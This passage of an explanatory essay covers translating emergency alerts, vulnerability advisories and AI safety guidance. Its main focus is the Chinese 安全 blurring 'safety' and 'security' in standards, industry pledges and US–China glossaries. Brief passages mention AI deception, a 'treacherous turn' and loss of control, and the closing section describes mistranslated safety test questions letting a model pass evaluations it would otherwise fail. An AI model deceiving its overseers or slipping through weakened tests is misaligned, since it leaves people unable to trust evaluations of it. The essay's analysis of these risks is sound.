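The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, is extending this idea. It decided in *Emergency Alert System; Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2023) that phones should be able to display ready-made messages in the 13 most common languages after English, and in American Sign Language. By January 2025 it had templates for the 18 most common and urgent kinds of alert, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Paves Way for Multilingual Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2025). The FCC has given carriers until 12 June 2028 to support the templates.

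APCO International's *FCC Advances New Enhancements for Wireless Emergency Alerts* explains that the official sending an alert picks a template, which each phone shows in its default language. According to the Southeast ADA Center, the English text that follows a sign-language video has fill-in fields for the agency, the area, the expected end time of the danger and an optional link.

Eighteen template messages in 13 languages make 234 short translations. Professionals can check them all long before a storm, which is impossible for text a forecaster has just written. The templates also don't require a translation company during the emergency, so they could still be used if a contract lapsed. An error in a template would appear in every alert that used it, but people would have many chances to spot it and would have to correct it only once.

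Templates can't include details specific to an emergency. A template can tell people to evacuate, but it can't explain that the bridge on the usual route has collapsed. If the link leads to a page in English, people who can't read English won't be able to get those details there either. Templates also help only when officials choose to use them. GAO found that state and local authorities, whose alerts may include evacuation orders, sent most of their alerts only in English between December 2019 and December 2024.

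Templates are therefore safer for the few sentences that tell people to act at once, while machine translation can be used for the longer forecast, which cannot be written in advance.

### Two vulnerability databases

Translators of vulnerability databases are under less time pressure than translators of storm warnings, but they have far more text to work on. In Spain, professionals at INCIBE translate CVE descriptions by hand.

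Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) runs a similar database called JVN iPedia. It added 11,257 entries from the US vulnerability database in the last three months of 2025, or about 122 a day, according to IPA's *Vulnerability Countermeasure Information Database JVN iPedia Registration Status* (2026). At the end of the year, the Japanese version had 265,431 entries, 93 percent of them from the US database.

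IPA writes that it collects and translates this information but doesn't explain how. The Japanese original, *脆弱性対策情報データベース JVN iPedia の登録状況* (2026), is no more specific. The volume of text doesn't show whether IPA uses machine translation. CVE descriptions average 356 characters, or roughly 55 words, so a quarter's entries come to about 620,000 words. Five people could translate that in a quarter at 2,000 words a day, the rate that Valeros and colleagues assumed for a human translator.

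Some of the text may need neither a translator nor a translation system. Many of the Japanese titles follow the pattern "the [flaw] vulnerability in [product]", with a standard label for the type of flaw and a product name filled in. Software could assemble such titles from approved parts, much like phone alerts.

New entries on the JVN iPedia website normally take "about 2 to 4 weeks" to appear because of the need for accuracy, vendors' responses, priorities and the number of vulnerabilities, according to the site's FAQ. The FAQ is undated and the latest date it mentions is in May 2008, so the figure may be many years old. The 2 to 4 weeks also cover the whole process of collecting and checking the information, so faster translation might shorten the wait very little.

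Japanese administrators can learn about urgent flaws sooner from Japan Vulnerability Notes (JVN), a portal where IPA and the response centre JPCERT/CC aim to publish as soon as possible. All 20 of the most-read entries in JVN iPedia in late 2025 came from JVN rather than the US database. Keeping a faster portal for urgent flaws looks sensible, as long as someone adds foreign flaws to it when attackers start to exploit them.

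### Late or flawed

An agency that can publish a machine translation now or a checked one later has to compare two kinds of harm. Let *p* be the chance that the machine version contains a critical error. Let *W* be the harm if readers have nothing until the checked version arrives, and *L* the extra harm if they act on the error instead of having nothing. Publishing at once is better on average when:

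(1 − *p*) × *W* > *p* × *L*

This is the same as *L* ÷ *W* < (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. If one machine translation in 20 has a critical error, the right-hand side is 19, so the agency should publish at once unless a wrong translation would do at least 19 times as much harm as a late one. If half of the translations have a critical error, the agency should publish at once only if a wrong translation would do less harm than a late one.

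For a tornado warning, *W* is close to the whole value of the warning, because the storm will have passed before a translator finishes. Many errors would leave readers little worse off than no warning would, except those that send people towards the danger, such as upstairs instead of down. Officials at two of the weather service's regional offices told GAO that AI was the only way to translate effectively in real time, according to Smart Cities Dive, and for detailed warnings they are probably right.

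For a security advisory, *W* is high if attackers are already using the flaw and low if they aren't. *L* is high if an error makes administrators think, wrongly, that their version is safe, because they will stop looking.

The language matters at least as much. In Seattle, 24 percent of the machine-translated Spanish documents and 97 percent of the Somali ones contained a clinically impactful error, which puts the limit at about 3 for Spanish and 0.03 for Somali. The true limits are higher, because those counts include errors that would only delay care. Even so, an agency could easily be justified in publishing unreviewed Spanish translations but not unreviewed Somali ones.

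### Cases of harm and near harm

Reports that a bad translation hurt someone often leave it unclear whether a person, a machine or the lack of any translation was responsible.

| Event | What went wrong | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Saragosa, Texas, 1987 | Literal Spanish version of a tornado warning | Almost certainly a person |
| New York, 2021 | Flood victims may not have understood the warnings | No translation, if language was a cause |
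| Kentucky, 2021 | A family misunderstood alerts in English | No translation at first |
| Hurricane Beryl, 2024 | "Storm surge" became "cyclonic dizziness" | Facebook's machine translation |

Yoksoulian writes that the 1987 Saragosa tornado killed or injured 151 of the town's 183 residents. A Spanish-language radio station broadcast the warning, but the literal translation failed because "warning" has no Spanish equivalent. Broadcasters had no automatic translation at the time, so this was a human error.

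The explanation is also too simple. Spanish has several words for a warning, and the weather service now uses "advertencias". It is harder to convey the official difference between a "watch", which means that a tornado is possible, and a "warning", which means that one is present or imminent. Translation may not have been the main problem, since the standard study of the disaster, which Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues cite, is titled "The lack of warnings before the Saragosa tornado".

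The evidence from New York is suggestive at most. When the remnants of Hurricane Ida flooded the city in 2021, nearly all of the 11 people who died in basement homes were of Asian descent, according to an NBC report that Bozeman quotes. Stiefel and Manning (2024), in *Fine-tuning AI Language Translation Models for NWS Applications*, count 18 deaths from the storm and say more than half of the victims spoke neither English nor Spanish. But people in basements were in the greatest danger regardless of language. Bozeman lists the case under "possible" tragedies, with a question mark.

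The Kentucky case has a clearer chain of events. During a tornado in December 2021, a Spanish-speaking family took the English alerts to mean that they should shelter on a higher floor. Then an alert in Spanish told them to go to the lowest part of the house. They moved just before the storm destroyed the second floor, they later told Trujillo-Falcón, who described the interview to Kemp. This is good evidence that a translated alert can save lives, but not evidence for machine translation, because the weather service first released automatic translations to the public in 2023.

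During Hurricane Beryl, the National Hurricane Center posted a correct Spanish message with the term "marejada ciclónica" (storm surge), and Facebook's automatic translation into English garbled it several times. The errors caused alarm and jokes, but apparently no injuries. Even an agency that checks its own translations carefully cannot control how a browser or social network later translates the text.

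Facebook's software also produced the error in the best-known case involving the police, an arrest in Israel over a mistranslated "good morning". A similar case in computer security would be hard to recognise. After a break-in, investigators may find that an administrator never installed a patch, but they have little reason to ask which language the administrator read the advisory in.

These cases cannot provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many translations people read without harm. The reported cases are also unusual, since readers share an absurd phrase like "cyclonic dizziness" but overlook an error in a fluent sentence.

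The weather service could measure its own rate of critical errors fairly cheaply, because it archives its automatic translations. Bilingual graders could mark a random sample of past warnings in each language, mixed with human translations of the same texts, as graders did in Seattle. If they found no critical errors in 300 warnings, the true rate would probably be below 1 percent.

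## AI safety guidance compared across languages

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to stress national security and criminal misuse. This change is hard to report in Chinese, which normally uses 安全 (anquan) for both "safety" and "security". Both names would usually be translated as 人工智能安全研究所.

The Chinese word 安全 is a correct translation of both "safety" and "security", so a glossary check or a bilingual editor would find nothing wrong, even though the reader would lose the distinction. By contrast, when a system mistranslates "firewall" or "watch", an editor can restore the right word.

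### One word for accidents and attacks

Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All anquan Is the Same"), argues that using *anquan* for both safety and security causes damage in engineering. Zhao, who works on cybersecurity at Wuhan University, separates the two ideas by the direction of the harm. Safety is about whether a system will harm the people and things around it, while security is about whether outside threats will harm the system. A self-driving car that fails to detect pedestrians in fog has a safety problem, and one that lets a stranger change its software has a security problem.

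Several technical phrases collapse when 安全 stands for both:

| English | Chinese with 安全 for both | Zhao's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 人工智能安全 | 人工智能安全 |
| AI security | 人工智能安全 | 人工智能安保 |
| Safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) | 安全论证 | 安全论证 |
| Security case (the same for security) | 安全论证 | 安保论证 |
| Safety-security co-assurance (coordinated work on both) | 安全-安全协同保证 | 安全-安保协同保障 |
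| Security-informed safety (safety analysis that considers attacks) | 安全知悉的安全 | 安保知情安全 |

In the usual Chinese, the last two come out as "anquan-anquan co-assurance" and "anquan-informed anquan".

Zhao gives an example of how this could mislead a reviewer. A carmaker claims in its safety case that the car can cope with every dangerous situation its engineers have identified. An attacker could bypass the signature check on software updates and install one that changes how the car detects objects. This is a security threat, but it defeats the safety claim. If the documents use 安全问题 ("anquan problems") for both kinds of problem, reviewers may ask only whether the engineers considered enough dangerous situations, and not how the car verifies its updates.

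The example is plausible but hypothetical. Zhao doesn't describe a real review that went wrong this way or measure how often readers misunderstand 安全. Zhao accepts that Chinese researchers know the difference between safety and security, and that context can often make the meaning clear within a single field. The risk is greater in AI guidance, where one document may cover both a model behaving badly and someone stealing it.

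A machine translation system can correctly translate both "safety" and "security" into Chinese as 安全, which loses the distinction between them. When it translates 安全 into English, it has to choose one of the two words, and nothing in the English shows the reader that it made a choice. Back-translation is little help, since "AI security" may return from Chinese as "AI safety" simply because that phrase is more common. A glossary can't settle which word is meant either, because an accurate entry for 安全 has to list both.

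### A separate word for security

Zhao wants technical writers to keep 安全 for safety and use 安保 (anbao) for security. Chinese speakers already use 安保 for the protection of people and buildings, as in the 安保 arrangement China's embassy in Peru has with the Peruvian police and an association of Chinese companies. Zhao found other words too narrow. 安防 (anfang) suggests burglar alarms and surveillance cameras, and another candidate covers only confidentiality.

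Chinese has established terms for information security (信息安全) and cybersecurity (网络安全). Zhao argues that together they don't cover all of security, which also includes guarding buildings, checking suppliers and preventing the theft of model weights.

Zhao answers three objections:

- **The old names are fixed.** Laws, standards and textbooks all use 安全 for security, as in the Cybersecurity Law (网络安全法). Zhao considers this the strongest objection, and would keep official names in citations while using the new word in fresh writing. Zhao adds that the old usage makes change more urgent, because the ambiguity also gets into checklists and database fields, where no context can repair it.
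- **安保 doesn't sound like computing.** Neither did "firewall", "sandbox" or "cloud" at first.
- **Safety and security overlap.** So do causes and symptoms in medicine, but doctors still need separate words for them.

The reply to the third objection is convincing, but the reply to the first has a drawback that Zhao plays down. For years, Chinese readers would see both 网络安全 and 网络安保 for cybersecurity, and some would assume they meant different things. Translation systems trained on existing text would also keep using 安全 unless a glossary specified 安保.

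One of Zhao's seven writing rules avoids this drawback by asking writers to put the English word in brackets at first use, as in 安全性 (safety). That would help even if 安保 never catches on, and it would give a translation system the English word to use. Zhao expects the new word to disappear if it doesn't make communication easier.

### One standard, two English titles

Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets requirements for chatbots and other generative AI services offered to the public. Its own English title is "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses "Basic Safety Requirements" instead.

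CSET explained the change in a translator's note. It wrote "safety" in most places because it judged that the standard is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, instead used "security" throughout its summary of a 2024 document on which the standard is based. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, used both words for the standard's list of risks.

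CSET has translated the title of a Chinese standard on training data inconsistently. Its *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation of the draft, has "Safety Specifications" in the title. Six months later, working with the same translation company and editor, CSET cited the finished standard as "Security Specifications". The change may be justified, since 数据安全 is the established term for data security, but a reader who searches for one title won't find the other.

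| Chinese text | One English version | Another English version |
|---|---|---|
| Title of GB/T 45654-2025 | Basic security requirements (official) | Basic Safety Requirements (CSET) |
| Areas covered | Training data security, model security, security measures (SESEC, on the 2024 document) | Training data safety, model safety, safety measures (CSET, on the standard) |
| 主要安全风险, the list of risks | Main Safety and Security Risks (Colville) | Main Safety Risks (CSET) |
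| Title of the training-data standard | Safety Specifications (CSET, draft) | Security Specifications (CSET, final) |

TC260, the committee behind the standard, also wrote a document whose English title is "AI Safety Governance Framework". AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024) summarises it. The Chinese titles of the standard and the framework use the same word for "safety" and "security", but someone who reads only the official English titles could conclude that TC260 has one policy on safety and another on security.

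CSET's choice of "safety" is reasonable for much of the standard, but some parts concern attacks. For example, companies must audit their code for vulnerabilities and check their models for backdoors. CSET translates the code audits as "security audits", so its translators evidently chose between "safety" and "security" sentence by sentence.

Neither "safety" nor "security" conveys the standard's main concern. At least 90 percent of a model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks. A company must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". According to Colville, the list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. In English, "safety" usually suggests preventing accidents and "security" preventing attacks, but a chatbot that criticises the government involves neither.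 CSET's note explains that 安全 is ambiguous, but a browser's translate button gives no such explanation.

### Two readings of a Chinese pledge

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺). AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the English text, switches between "safety" and "security". The companies promise to set up "safety teams" and "safety and security risk management mechanisms". They also promise to assess "security risks" such as bias, discrimination and uncontrollable elements in AI agents, which most English-speaking specialists would call safety risks. The English word is therefore a poor guide to which kind of risk the companies mean.

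The list of signatories in AGORA's copy also has a translation problem. It names DeepSeek as "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research Co., Ltd." "DeepQuest" is a fair literal translation of the company's Chinese name, and could have come from a person or a program. A researcher who searches the list for "DeepSeek" would conclude that the company hadn't signed.

Two analysts drew very different conclusions from the pledge. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found it similar to the Seoul Commitments of May 2024, in which 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and one Chinese firm, Zhipu, promised to guard against severe risks from advanced AI. In both, companies promise red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), openness about what models can and can't do, and dedicated staff. Some of the wording is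 identical, and Singer believes the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

Singer also concedes some differences. Companies that sign the Seoul Commitments agree to define red lines, meaning levels of risk they will not accept, and to plan what they will do if a model crosses them. The Chinese pledge focuses more on protecting data and infrastructure and includes a line on open-source models. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wants AI to boost the economy.

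Colville replied in July 2025 that the similar wording is misleading, because the Chinese state puts political security first. The evidence comes mostly from the standard GB/T 45654-2025 and related material. The standard requires companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. A set of sample questions, sold as a supplement to the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville added that ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the standards, so they knew what the authorities meant by 安全.

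Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's recommended none and instead described the government's efforts to preserve minority cultures. Alibaba's recommended some and praised official initiatives. Colville asked in English, so the ambiguity of 安全 can't explain the answers.

If every Chinese text already used Zhao's two words, some of the confusion caused by translation would disappear, but the main disagreement, which is over policy, would remain.

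| Difference | Source |
|---|---|
| The standard is about "security" in one English title and "safety" in another | Translation |
| The English pledge calls bias a "security risk" | Translation |
| The pledge sets no red lines | Policy |
| The standard's list of risks begins with political content | Policy |
| A 2024 technical document mentions long-term risks such as AI deception, but the first draft of the national standard doesn't | Policy |

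The last row comes from *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of government-linked Chinese institutions that do work similar to that of the British and American AI safety institutes. The survey also cites the analyst Matt Sheehan on a third meaning of 安全. In Communist Party documents, the phrase "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" AI has historically referred to national security and China's own control over the technology. This meaning doesn't clearly fit Zhao's distinction between accidents and attacks.

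Policies can differ even when they use the same unambiguous word. "Red-teaming" appears in both pledges and is easy to translate, but for Singer it means a search for severe threats, while for Colville it includes checking that a chatbot gives the approved answer about Taiwan.

Colville gives strong evidence for what the standard requires, but weaker evidence for what the pledge means. The standard mainly covers services that can influence public opinion, while the pledge covers how companies develop and deploy AI in general. Singer is right that the two pledges share many promises, but the Chinese one doesn't mention weapons, catastrophe or political content. Its closest reference to weapons or catastrophe is the phrase "uncontrollable elements".

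A company can also test for both kinds of risk. FlagEval, a test platform from the government-funded Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has a category for "safety and values". According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, this category covers help with cyberattacks and leaks of private data as well as slander of the Communist Party. A foreign regulator could learn very little from a high score in it without the results for each risk. Asking each company which tests it runs and what its models scored is probably the best way to settle the argument about the pledge.

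### Spanish, German, French and Japanese

Other languages divide the ground differently.

| Language | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | seguridad | seguridad |
| German | Sicherheit | Sicherheit |
| French | sûreté or sécurité | sécurité or sûreté |
| Japanese | 安全 (anzen) | セキュリティ (sekyuriti) |

Spanish and German, like Chinese, use the same word for safety and security, so specialists often add another word to show which they mean. German engineers write "funktionale Sicherheit" for functional safety and "IT-Sicherheit" for computer security. This works less well for AI, because "KI-Sicherheit" could mean either AI safety or AI security.

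French has separate words for safety and security, but their meanings depend on the field. In nuclear power, "sûreté" means safety and "sécurité" means security, while in civil aviation the meanings are reversed. A translation system has learned from both kinds of text, so a French reader can't rely on it to use either word consistently.

Japanese distinguishes safety from security by borrowing the English word for security. But it writes "safety" with the same characters as the Chinese 安全, so when a system copies those characters from a Chinese text about hacking, Japanese readers think the text is about safety rather than security.

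"Alignment", the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, poses a different problem because its usual translations also have everyday meanings. Spanish "alineación" can mean a football team's line-up, Japanese アライメント can mean the alignment of a car's wheels, and Chinese 对齐 can mean the alignment of text on a page. A translation system will usually get "AI alignment" right, but it has less context when the sentence is only "alignment failed".

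*Japanese translation of AI safety terms*, a list taken from the Japanese edition of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, shows how even a careful human translation can make a subject harder to find. Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is the moment when an AI that behaved well while it was weak becomes strong enough to turn on people. The Japanese edition uses 面従腹背, an idiom for obeying in public and disobeying in private. The idiom reads well, but a search for it will return pages about disloyal people instead of AI. It also loses the "turn", because it describes a lasting attitude rather than a sudden change.

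Other terms have competing translations. Bostrom's book and Wikipedia use different Japanese names for "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 presents a similar difficulty. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that its most literal translation is "general-purpose AI", but it can also mean "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which often implies a far more advanced system. The EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers models already on the market. Someone who reads about the code in Chinese could easily think the EU has written rules for AGI.

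### Two glossaries side by side

Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have organised unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. According to Brookings (2025), the participants realised early on that they needed shared definitions to understand each other's positions precisely.

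American and Chinese experts decided to write two glossaries of AI terms instead of one. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines each term as the American experts understand it, and the Chinese experts give their own definitions in their own publications. Neither side speaks for its government. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, explains in China Daily that comparing definitions shows where the two sides see risks differently, and why. China Daily misses this point when it describes the result, in the same article, as a shared glossary that provides a common framework.

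The work is slow. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the experts proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Familiar terms need defining even in English. The American definition of "existential risk" sets the threshold at permanent harm to 20 percent of the world's population, or the loss of half the world's infrastructure or livable environment, while many philosophers reserve the term for human extinction or something equally final.

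In January 2026, both sides added "loss of control". Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), printed in Chinese and English, notes that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term (失控) as applied to AI, and proposes one.

| | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system | The system fails to operate as humans intended, or humans can't effectively oversee it and intervene |
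| What it includes | Misalignment, deception, self-improvement, self-replication | Mismatched goals, failures of resource management, gradual drift; also extremists who obtain weapons knowledge from AI |

The two definitions overlap a good deal, but the Chinese one is broader. If a terrorist gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, the Chinese glossary classifies this as a loss of control over dangerous knowledge. Most English-speaking specialists would call it misuse, because the chatbot did what its user asked. Read literally, the Chinese definition also covers any system that fails to work as intended, which could include an ordinary software fault.

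The difference could matter in negotiations. Before a US–China dialogue in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, urged officials to share their concerns about "loss of control". Even with flawless interpretation, two delegations could agree to prevent it and have different ideas of what they had promised.

The English and Chinese versions of the Tsinghua CISS glossary differ on testing for the risk of losing control. The English says "Developers will be required to conduct regular testing", but the Chinese, 开发者定期进行测试, means only that developers conduct regular testing. Chinese policy documents often leave out words like "must", so the translator may have understood the intention correctly. Still, an American reader would take the English to mean a future legal requirement, when the Chinese could be a recommendation.

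CSET's Chinese Technical Glossary is a public spreadsheet that gives an English translation for each Chinese term, often with alternatives and a translator's note, and the date of the last change. It translates AI对齐 as "AI alignment", and its notes mark some translations as tentative. Translators can use it to keep terms consistent, and someone could load it into a translation system. It would correctly translate 失控 as "loss of control", but readers would still need the definitions from both sides to understand the disagreement about terrorists.

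### Translator credits and test questions

CSET's translation of the standard lists the translation company, the editor and the date, and links to the Chinese original and an archived copy, so a reader who doubts a sentence can have it checked against the original. The credits don't show whether the company used machine translation. Translated editions of widely read documents, such as the EU's code or the International AI Safety Report (a review of AI risks by a large group of experts), would be easier to trust if they included the same details and disclosed any use of machine translation.

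Nobody appears to have published an error rate for machine translation of AI safety guidance. The closest evidence is probably the errors in technical terms that small open models made when they translated papers and talks on language technology into French. AI safety guidance uses much of the same vocabulary, but it also uses newer terms and, in Chinese, the word 安全, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

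Zhao's paper could provide an easy test because it exists in full in both languages. Researchers could replace every 安保 in the Chinese version with 安全, have several systems translate it into English, and count how often each one recovers "security" where Zhao wrote it. They would need to use systems trained before May 2026, since the training data of newer ones may include the English version.

Error rates also seem to be missing for translated safety tests, where a mistake could do more damage. The Chinese standard's question bank has to cover every language a service supports, and machine translation is an obvious way to produce so many questions. If a question about how to hide a rootkit were mistranslated as one about how to hide a kit for roots, a model could pass with a harmless answer about gardening, without being tested on rootkits.

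Errors like this make a model look safer than it is. If *f* is the share of the original questions that draw a harmful answer, and *m* is the share that become harmless in translation, the test will measure:

measured failure rate = (1 − *m*) × *f*

A model that fails 12 percent of the original questions should miss the Chinese standard's 90 percent requirement. If a sixth of the questions become harmless in translation, its measured failure rate drops to 10 percent and it passes. Translation errors that make innocent questions sound dangerous would lead a good model to refuse questions that the standard requires it to answer. Bilingual reviewers could catch both kinds of error by reading the questions before the test, since a test is less urgent than a storm warning and can be delayed for review.
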